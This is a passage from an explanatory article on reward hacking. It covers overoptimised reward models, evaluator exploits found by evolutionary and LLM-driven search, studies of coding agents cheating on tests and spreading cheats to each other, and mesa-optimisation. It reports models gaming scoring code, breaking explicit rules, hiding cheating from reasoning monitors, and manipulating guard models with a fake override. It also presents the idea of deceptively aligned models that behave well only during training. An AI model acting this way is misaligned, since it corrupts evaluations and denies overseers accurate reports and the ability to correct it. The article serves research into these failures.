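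| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 100 | about $10^{43}$ to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |

If errors in the score are normally distributed, a higher score is stronger evidence of quality. But if they follow a power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

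Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when quality is bounded. As N grows, best-of-N approaches the highest possible quality if the error is normal, levels off if it is Laplace, and ends up no better than a random answer if it follows a power law. Best-of-N can do even worse than random if the error is normal but varies most for bad answers, which is the situation Yano and colleagues describe.

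Quality may start to fall only when the number of candidates, N, is large, so testing up to some N cannot show that a larger N is safe. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates. When the error had a very heavy tail, quality fell within that range at every strength of correlation they tried. With a milder power law, quality was still rising at N = 512, although it must eventually fall.

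### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving away from the starting model. They usually measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model. They hope that a nearby model will give answers like those on which the reward model is accurate.

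Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that limiting a model's KL divergence from the original model can fail to prevent it from exploiting the proxy score if that score has a heavy tail. They called this failure "catastrophic Goodhart". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a model can then stay within any KL limit, however small, and still reach any average proxy score, however high.

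For example, suppose the starting model has a probability of $1/t^2$ of giving an answer that scores above $t$, so it gives an answer that scores above a million with probability $10^{-12}$. Suppose a second model gives such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the first. Its average score is about 2,000 higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about $0.001\times\ln(10^{9})$, or 0.02. Since 99.9% of its answers come from the same distribution as before, their average true quality has hardly changed. If scores were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, giving answers that score above a million 0.1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 500 million.

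This proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. If the starting model gives an answer with probability $10^{-12}$, that answer would almost never appear during training, so there would be nothing to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues also note that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. For some experiments, they had to create the heavy tails themselves.

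Best-of-N is less exposed because it can't make any set of answers more than N times as likely. To give those million-point answers a probability of 0.1%, it would need about a billion draws. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound under the assumption that scores satisfy

$$P(|r|>t)\leq 2\exp\left(-(t/K)^\theta\right)$$

for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. The average score of best-of-N then grows no faster than about $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$, so it avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. But the assumption rules out power laws. With the $1/t^2$ tail, the top score grows like $\sqrt N$. The bound also limits only the proxy score. Normal scores satisfy the assumption with $\theta=2$, and with normal scores accuracy can still fall to zero if wrong answers have the wider spread.

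### How far quality falls in experiments

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this decline by treating one reward model as the intended goal. They trained other reward models to imitate this "gold" model and optimised language models against the imitations. According to the summary in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the gold score first rose and then fell, and the effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data.

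Khalaf and colleagues used the same design in 2025, with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between answers, and in some runs 25% of the labels were noisy. Some proxies produced the rise and fall. Others matched the gold model so poorly that it was best not to optimise at all.

A gold reward model is itself a proxy for what people want. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 answers from a model with 3 billion weights and used an openly available reward model to pick among them. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. It also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder maths problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. By contrast, the averages in the tests by Yano and colleagues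 were still rising at N = 8,192, so the damage depends heavily on the reward model and the task.

### The geometry of a wrong turn

Reinforcement learning changes one model step by step instead of choosing among finished answers. Karwowski and colleagues show that it can go wrong even when the proxy reward contains no noise. They describe a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state, with earlier steps counting for more. Each policy $\pi$ becomes a point $\eta^\pi$ in a space with one coordinate for every pair of state and action. Its expected total reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates,

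$$J_R(\pi)=\eta^\pi\cdot R,$$

so every reward function $R$ corresponds to a direction in this space. The achievable policies fill a polytope, which is a solid with flat faces.

Training that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and can't continue in that direction. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

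On a flat map, for example, the proxy could be distance east and the true reward distance east plus distance north, so that their directions differ by 45 degrees. Training first moves east, which raises both. It then meets a wall that runs two steps south for every step east. Each step east along the wall raises the proxy by one but lowers the true reward by one, because it also requires two steps south.

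Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. The rule stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times what it would be if training moved straight in the proxy's direction. On the map, with $\theta = 45^\circ$, $\sin\theta$ is 0.71, and sliding along the wall gains only $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, per unit, so the rule stops training at the wall. As long as $\theta$ is at least as large as the actual angle, the true reward cannot have fallen by then.

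But the rule would also stop at a wall that runs two steps *north* for every step east. The proxy again gains 0.45 per unit there, although the true reward would rise by three for each step east. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They generated the rewards at random, so that figure doesn't estimate how often real training goes wrong. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

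### Errors that do no harm

Some differences between the proxy and the true reward are harmless, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy-gradient training, which makes an output more probable when its reward is above the model's current average. In the simplest version of their analysis, each output $y$ has its own logit (a number that determines its probability relative to the others), which changes at the rate

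$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its proxy reward and $V$ the average proxy reward.

Wrongly giving a below-average reward to any output but the best usually does little damage, because training only makes that output rarer. Errors on very improbable outputs also matter little, because the output's probability, $\pi(y)$, multiplies their effect. But for the proof of this to cover longer training, the output has to be exponentially rarer. Similarly, in best-of-N, an exploit that appears once in a million answers has little effect until N approaches a million.

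An error in the proxy reward can help if it keeps training from getting stuck on a mediocre output. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 10%, and everything else has −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre output's logit then grows about 89 times as fast as the best one's, because the model produces it much more often. The model can end up producing the mediocre output almost every time, and then learning nearly stops. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, training moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

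They saw the same effect when they trained a language model to satisfy two writing constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. But in some cases half credit worked and the stricter reward failed. The proofs assume a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, and practical use is still limited. Shang and colleagues designed a test of reward models that ignores errors likely to be harmless. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

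### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for best-of-N is to draw fewer answers. Without using an answer key, Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores as they arrive, assume that the higher-scoring one contains the correct answers, and stop once N passes the estimated crossover. With the 1.7-billion-weight reward model and a limit of 8,192 answers, this rule drew 28% fewer answers and left overall accuracy unchanged. But it often stops too late. On the problems where accuracy eventually fell as N grew, it reached 7.9% instead of 3.7%, which is still only half the accuracy at N = 32.

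Limiting N can improve accuracy when the limit is chosen using answers of known quality. Gui and colleagues chose limits using half of their data and tested them on the other half. On the six bad combinations, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using N = 32. The gain across all 65 combinations was only 0.9 points, because most of them needed no limit. Their measure of quality among the top scores predicted well where a limit would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well.

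A softer method than best-of-N picks answer $i$ from the N candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one makes it nearly the same as best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues simulated a proxy that was misleading only for the top 5% of scores. Once N reached about 50, the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. Finding that $\lambda$ requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known.

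Another approach is pessimism, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers because the reward model is less reliable on them. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the squared error from each score. One long, wrong answer that had ranked first out of 1,000 dropped to 996th. The table shows accuracy in percent at N = 512.

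| Method | GSM8K | Harder maths | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Part of the benefit may come from format, since the penalty favours answers that look like ordinary ones and follow the required layout. It would also count against an unusual but correct answer. The method needs an extra network and a well-chosen penalty. A more accurate network can be worse, because it also learns to reproduce the reward model's activity on unusual answers.

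*Quantilisation* means choosing at random from the top fraction $q$ of candidates instead of taking the best one. This makes any kind of answer at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was before selection. If the model produces an exploit once in a million answers, quantilisation with $q=0.1$ selects it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, however many candidates the search considers. Best-of-N with 1,000 draws could raise that probability to 1 in 1,000.

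In the example with means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1 and 1.5, choosing at random from the top tenth of a large pool gives a correct answer 62% of the time. Best-of-N reaches 65% at its peak but falls to 22% at N = 1,000. Choosing from the top hundredth gives only 41%, so $q$ has to be chosen as carefully as N. When the score is accurate, quantilisation also returns worse answers than best-of-N, because it picks a typical answer from the top group instead of the best one.

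## Exploits found by evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

Unlike best-of-N, which selects only once, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning feed their winners back into the search, so an exploit that turns up once can shape everything that comes later. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like motion, but the early winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some did somersaults to keep moving. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected this and 31 other stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose the stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

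### How an exploit takes over a search

Sims's creatures evolved to fall instead of walk. Tall bodies that could pick up speed by falling were much easier for random variation to produce than joints that move in a coordinated way. The score was average speed, so fallers scored well and left more offspring, some of them taller still. Because the population had a limited number of places, every faller also took a place from some clumsy walker whose descendants might eventually have walked well.

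Copying can spread an exploit through a population quickly. Suppose one exploiter appears in a population of 1,000 and exploiters leave twice as many copies as the rest. The ratio of exploiters to non-exploiters doubles each generation, from 1 to 999 at the start to about even after 10 generations and 16 to 1 after 14. A new exploit is most likely to die out in the first few generations. If the number of copies each exploiter leaves varies randomly around an average of two (following a Poisson distribution), the exploit dies out about 20% of the time, but with an average of 1.1 it dies out about 82% of the time.

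In reinforcement learning, attempts compete for probability instead of places. As training makes the exploit more likely, honest attempts become rarer because the probabilities must add up to one. The start is slower than in evolution. Take the simplified policy-gradient model that Shang and colleagues analysed, with just two outputs, an exploit that earns 1 and an honest answer that earns $r<1$. The exploit's probability $p$ then changes at the rate

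$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2(1-r)\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

While $p$ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, because the model rarely tries the exploit and each success raises a small probability only slightly. The exploit takes over after a time of roughly $1/\big(2(1-r)p_0\big)$, where $p_0$ is its starting probability, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. In the evolving population, the same difference adds only three or four generations, if at least one copy of the exploit exists.

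Some exploits break the scoring for every candidate. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments with GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolution. Programs were scored on how closely their output matched a set of target files. After one candidate deleted those files, the scoring code gave every candidate perfect marks, so selection no longer favoured working programs over broken ones.

### Why stronger searchers find more exploits

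If each attempt in a search has probability $p$ of producing an exploit, the probability of finding it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is one in a million, the search has a 1% chance of finding the exploit in 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3 million. Until the search tries the exploit, it has no effect on which candidates survive, however high it would score.

A stronger searcher raises $p$. If it proposes the same exploit once in a thousand attempts, it needs only 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Random mutation is unlikely to assemble an exploit that requires several correct changes at once, but a language model that understands the task can write all of them in one attempt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models now use exploits with more steps, and that the steps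 are more complex.

Knowing how the score is calculated also helps models find exploits. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told language models to cheat on KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast programs for graphics chips. It measures speed relative to a reference program, so slowing the reference down raises the score. In 49 attempts at one task, models that couldn't see the scoring code never found this exploit. Models that could read the code used it twice, and one of them got a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times.

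### Exploits in program search with language models

In program search, a language model replaces random mutation. It receives some of the better programs found so far and writes variations on them, which an evaluator runs and scores.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used this method to write kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The evaluator checked whether each kernel gave correct results and measured its speed. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. One outside user who tried the kernels measured a threefold slowdown, according to a TechCrunch article reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Import AI (2025) recounts that a user who examined the code found the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which in some cases let a kernel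 avoid the correctness check. Such a kernel could be fast because it didn't have to do the computation. Sakana confirmed the exploit in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for mathematical objects. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems and described a "cheating phenomenon" in several. In one, they let it propose any function and scored the function by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always produced highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and received impossibly high scores.

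Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain at a given density of connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each one's triangle density against its connection density. It joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true lower limit is a curve made of arches, and a straight line between the feet of an arch passes beneath it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible. Georgiev and colleagues noticed because the area was smaller than a theorem allows. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that cannot pass below the true curve, and the search then converged on the right answer.

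An exploit can outscore an honest solution even when the honest solution is logically perfect. Georgiev and colleagues also invented a puzzle in which a player questions three guards, some of whom may lie, and then opens a door for a prize of up to \$110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the top prize, but they earned only \$83 on average because the guards were cheap language models that often misunderstood complicated questions. Clearer wording raised this to \$94. AlphaEvolve then tried manipulation, and a false announcement that an override had suspended the guards' roles earned the full \$110. Selection favoured the manipulative questions because the guards' mistakes lowered the scores of the honest ones.

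*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a reinforcement learning run at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over a weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, rose by 20% to about 64%. That would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team suspected an exploit because scores on other benchmarks had not risen. The tasks had come with their full history of code changes, where a model can look up answers.

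The evidence for these exploits came from an independent speed test, a theorem and other benchmarks, and nobody could have caught them by watching the score rise.

### How often agents cheat

Exploitable tests are common. Zhong and colleagues had three leading models look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without access to the scoring code. On 323 of them (16%), at least one model could pass without doing the work. Many tasks had several loopholes, and one that asked for a working virtual display had three.

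That figure comes from models instructed to cheat, but models also cheat when the instructions forbid it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Among agents that had not seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 9% of those running OpenAI's gpt-4.1 broke the rule, compared with 17% for gpt-5.6-terra, 44% for gpt-5.6-luna and 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Vaid suggests that alignment training may explain part of the differences between models.

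A cheating rate also depends on the tasks and on how cheating is detected. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, recorded much more cheating on problems whose tests contradict the instructions or demand an arbitrary answer, where an honest solution may fail however good it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since that model may miss some cases. Every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

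### Cheating that spreads between agents

An exploit can spread without training if agents read each other's work. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the problem, or it could cheat by making the test pass.

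Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment found that most of this rise came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

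The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments. These experiments used somewhat different sets of problems, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, without the sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| The sentence about acceptance, with an empty record | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
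| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating only slightly. The reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a way to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. Among agents with a warning in the team chat, 20% cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

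A single accepted cheat also sharply raised the cheating rate of other OpenAI models, to 86% for gpt-4.1 and 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude models may not do better than OpenAI models in other settings. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied exploits from a teammate's code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

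To test how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating therefore spread on only one programming problem, and it's unclear how often it would spread on others.

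Some of the spread may also come from seeing honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though no one had shown them how to cheat. No agents cheated when the record was empty.

Cheats spread through the shared record without any change to the models' weights, and the "accepted" label acted as the score. The tendency to cheat lasted as long as the conversation did. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

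The experiments also made cheating the only way to pass, so an honest solution's survival probability in the filter formula was zero. If honest solutions could pass too, accepted cheats would have to compete with them for attention. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### Changing the evaluator along with the candidates

The obvious remedy is to fix each loophole as the search finds it. Suppose an evaluator has three loopholes, and each attempt has a 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% chance of finding them, respectively. The search will find its first exploit after about 90 attempts on average. After the easiest loophole is fixed, finding the next exploit takes about 900 more attempts, and after the two easiest are fixed, finding the last takes about 10,000 more. Each repair increases the time to the next exploit, as long as the repair doesn't open a new loophole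 and the searcher doesn't get stronger.

Fixing one exploit sometimes opens another. Lehman and colleagues recount how Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced top-heavy creatures on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

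Charles Ofria wanted to remove every mutation that made a population of self-copying programs copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the faster ones. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to stop copying when they met those inputs. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that speed up copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment, so that there was no separate test to behave differently in, and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

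Zhong and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair with three language models. A "hacker" tries to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the scoring code to block each successful exploit, and a "solver" checks that honest work can still pass. The cycle ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. They then had a stronger model try exploits that others had published. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. One likely reason is that all the KernelBench tasks in the experiment share the same scoring code, so a repair for one protects the others, while Terminal Bench tasks have more tests of their own.

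When the stronger model had to find its own exploits on Terminal Bench, its success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The effect of a longer search depends on how those successes are spread across tasks. If the model could reliably exploit 17% of tasks and never the rest, more attempts would change little. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance on every task, ten attempts would be enough to exploit about 84% of them.

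The repaired evaluator can also reject valid solutions. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used a single reference solution as the honest solver. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and no one noticed at first because the reference solution didn't use it. Training against such an evaluator would select for programs that resemble the reference.

Models can also learn to exploit a monitor that watches for cheating during training. *Steering RL Training* tested monitors on coding models and found that even inaccurate ones reduced cheating, though they also tended to harm coding performance. But some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Vaid recounts a similar result from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. When they included the monitor's verdict in the reward and trained hard, the models kept cheating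 but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

Using many evaluators makes a search less dependent on any one evaluator's flaws. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models write both solvers for a type of logic problem and the objectives for ranking them. The search produced 414 solvers and 42 objectives, and objectives that agreed with the others counted more in the combined ranking. The combined ranking corrected one serious mistake by placing 172nd a solver that an expert-written objective had ranked second. The solver had ranked so high because its results on small problems suggested excellent performance on large ones, which no one had tested.

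Even so, the fastest solver came from a run that used the expert's objective alone, although a second such run did badly. Relying on agreement between objectives also has a weakness, because objectives that share a mistake agree too, and a solver that exploits that mistake would rise in the ranking. The same language model wrote most of the objectives, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra also had to limit what the agents could change, because agents with more freedom in early experiments had altered the evaluation scripts.

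### Why cheating does not identify an aim

Selection alone can produce behaviour that looks like deliberate evasion. Ofria's programs stopped replicating during every inspection without needing a plan. Mutation produced some programs that stopped when they received certain inputs, and those programs passed the test and survived.

Language models provide more evidence because they often write down their reasoning. MIRI cites a study in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. In the guard puzzle, AlphaEvolve's model proposed attacking the simulation instead of following its rules. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in AISI's tests and then took them anyway. Ignorance of the rule can't explain such cases, but they don't establish what the model was trying to achieve. Vaid notes that written reasoning can omit the real causes of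 a model's behaviour.

Changing the situation and seeing whether behaviour changes gives better evidence. Vaid argues that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. The effect of the sentence about acceptance fits this explanation, but it fits a desire to pass equally well, because agents can also learn from the sentence what will pass. When the record included a note acknowledging that the test was faulty, copying by gpt-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%, although cheating would still have worked. A desire to pass would not by itself explain that drop. Yet a third of agents copied cheats that the reviewer had almost always rejected, which neither permission nor a desire to pass explains well. They may have been following the only working example they had seen.

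## How a model's aims affect whether training keeps it

Training scores a model's behaviour, so an aim affects whether training keeps the model only through its effect on that behaviour. Some aims produce high-scoring behaviour much more reliably than others. A model that predicts which actions will score well, and prefers those actions, can do well even on problems for which it has no existing habit. The idea that optimisation might produce systems with their own aims is older than today's language models.

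### From optimisation daemons to mesa-optimisers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the word "daemon" for an optimiser that arises when another process optimises a system hard enough. The standard example in Arbital's *Optimization daemons* is natural selection, which favoured DNA that copied itself and eventually produced brains that make plans. At first, the brains' goals matched reproduction well. Once people began to share knowledge, their abilities grew quickly and their goals matched reproduction less reliably. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital article to about 2016 and notes that Wei Dai raised a similar idea on a mailing list.

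Arbital lists four safeguards and recommends having at least one wherever optimisation takes place. The optimisation could be too weak to produce a daemon, or the space of solutions too limited to contain one. An AI that optimises other systems could understand the danger well enough to avoid it, or could create only systems that share its goals and safety limits. Gradient descent cannot understand what it is building, so only the first two safeguards could apply to it.

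Hubinger and colleagues replaced "daemon" with "mesa-optimiser" in 2019, because the older word came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the system sound like a person. They also gave a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A mesa-optimiser is the whole trained network, not a smaller agent inside it. Since the definition concerns how a system works, behaviour alone can't show whether a network meets it.

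### When search produces another searcher

Training is less likely to produce a mesa-optimiser when simple rules are enough for the task. A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a program gains nothing by searching through possible games. Chess has far too many positions for a few simple rules to cover, and strong chess programs search ahead. Hubinger and colleagues expect internal search to be most useful when a model meets many different situations, because the model can work out what to do in each one as it arises.

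They illustrate this with a toy model. An environment has $N$ kinds of situation, and each requires a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining policies. It costs $f(x)$ bits to build a model that can do $x$ bits of its own search in every situation. The remaining bits go into tuning the model's habits, and the $N$ situations have to share them. Each situation therefore gets a total of

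$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

A bit of tuning helps in only one situation, but a bit of internal search helps in all of them. More search is therefore worth adding as long as the next bit costs less than $N$ bits of training. For example, if $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$, the best choices are:

| Kinds of situation | Bits from internal search | Bits from tuning | Total | Total without internal search |
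|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Internal search makes almost no difference with ten kinds of situation, but with 200 it is worth devoting all available resources to it. The model's assumption that nothing learned in one situation helps in another exaggerates this advantage.

Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a program that can find its way through any maze. If training favours short programs, it may produce a general path-finder even when the training data cont

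ains only one maze. A limit on computing time favours stored answers instead, because looking one up is faster than searching. Gradient descent also has to reach the mesa-optimiser through a series of small improvements, which may be difficult if a partly formed planner performs no better than a model without one.

### How a substitute aim can score well

A mesa-optimiser's internal objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between them as

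$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta E[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi E[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)].$$

The weights $\theta$ determine an internal objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, and the model follows the policy $\pi_\theta$ that scores best on it. Training selects the weights whose policy scores best on the training objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. It never compares the two objectives directly, so it can keep any internal objective that leads to a policy with a high training score.

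A model can do what training rewards as a side effect of pursuing its own internal objective. A robot that values the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A model can also do what training rewards as a means to its internal objective. A robot that values dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor if that is the easiest place to find dust, but may later vacuum the soil out of a plant pot. A mistaken belief can also lead a model to do what training rewards. A robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist will clean well as long as it believes that cleaning destroys dirt.

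In the maze with red doors, the red-seeker and the door-seeker scored equally. But a substitute aim can outscore the right one, even if the score is accurate, by saving the model work. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To know that it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain would avoid it without that reasoning. A model with limited computing time may likewise plan better if it pursues a good substitute directly.

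A penalty on slow models might therefore make mesa-optimisers less likely, but favour substitute aims in the ones that do arise. Substitute aims may also develop earlier in training, because they can require less knowledge. A robot that values sweeping for its own sake only needs to know how to sweep, while one that sweeps to get clean floors must also know how sweeping affects the floor.

### Behaving well to protect another aim

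With more training, a model should learn more about what scores well. Its objective may change to match, or it may keep its old objective and learn what training rewards simply as a fact about the world. If it then behaves well so that training won't change the old objective, Hubinger and colleagues call it *deceptively aligned*. For this to happen, its objective must concern what happens after its weights change. The model must have learned that training selects for a particular objective and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of being changed to end eventually.

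In one example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a small grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent plays five episodes, and the first two are training. If it goes to B during training, its objective changes to A for all later episodes, so an agent that heads straight for B gets there only once. An agent that goes to A in both training episodes keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three.

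This strategy works only if the agent cares enough about later episodes. If it valued each episode at less than about 68% of the one before, a single immediate visit to B would be worth more than three later ones. The agent also has to know when training ends. If it can't tell which episode it is in, the best it can do is to choose B with the same probability $p$ each time. The expected number of visits is then

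$$5p-7p^2+3p^3,$$

which is highest at $p=5/9$. (Hubinger and colleagues give 0.61, which does slightly worse.) Even the best $p$ gives only 1.13 visits on average, compared with three for an agent that knows when training ends.

A model might learn about its own situation without anyone intending it to. For example, developers might give data on current AI to a model that forecasts the prices of technology shares. The model's beliefs needn't be true to affect its behaviour, since a model that wrongly expects training to end might still behave well while it waits.

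Once a model does everything training rewards, its objective hardly affects its score, so training does little to change it. The outcome may therefore depend on whether training corrects the objective before the model learns to hide it. Deception also puts a model at a disadvantage, because looking for chances to stop pretending takes computation that an honest model could use for the task. Hubinger and colleagues thought this disadvantage might be small on difficult tasks, but they presented the whole analysis as speculative.

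### Patterns that cause their own selection

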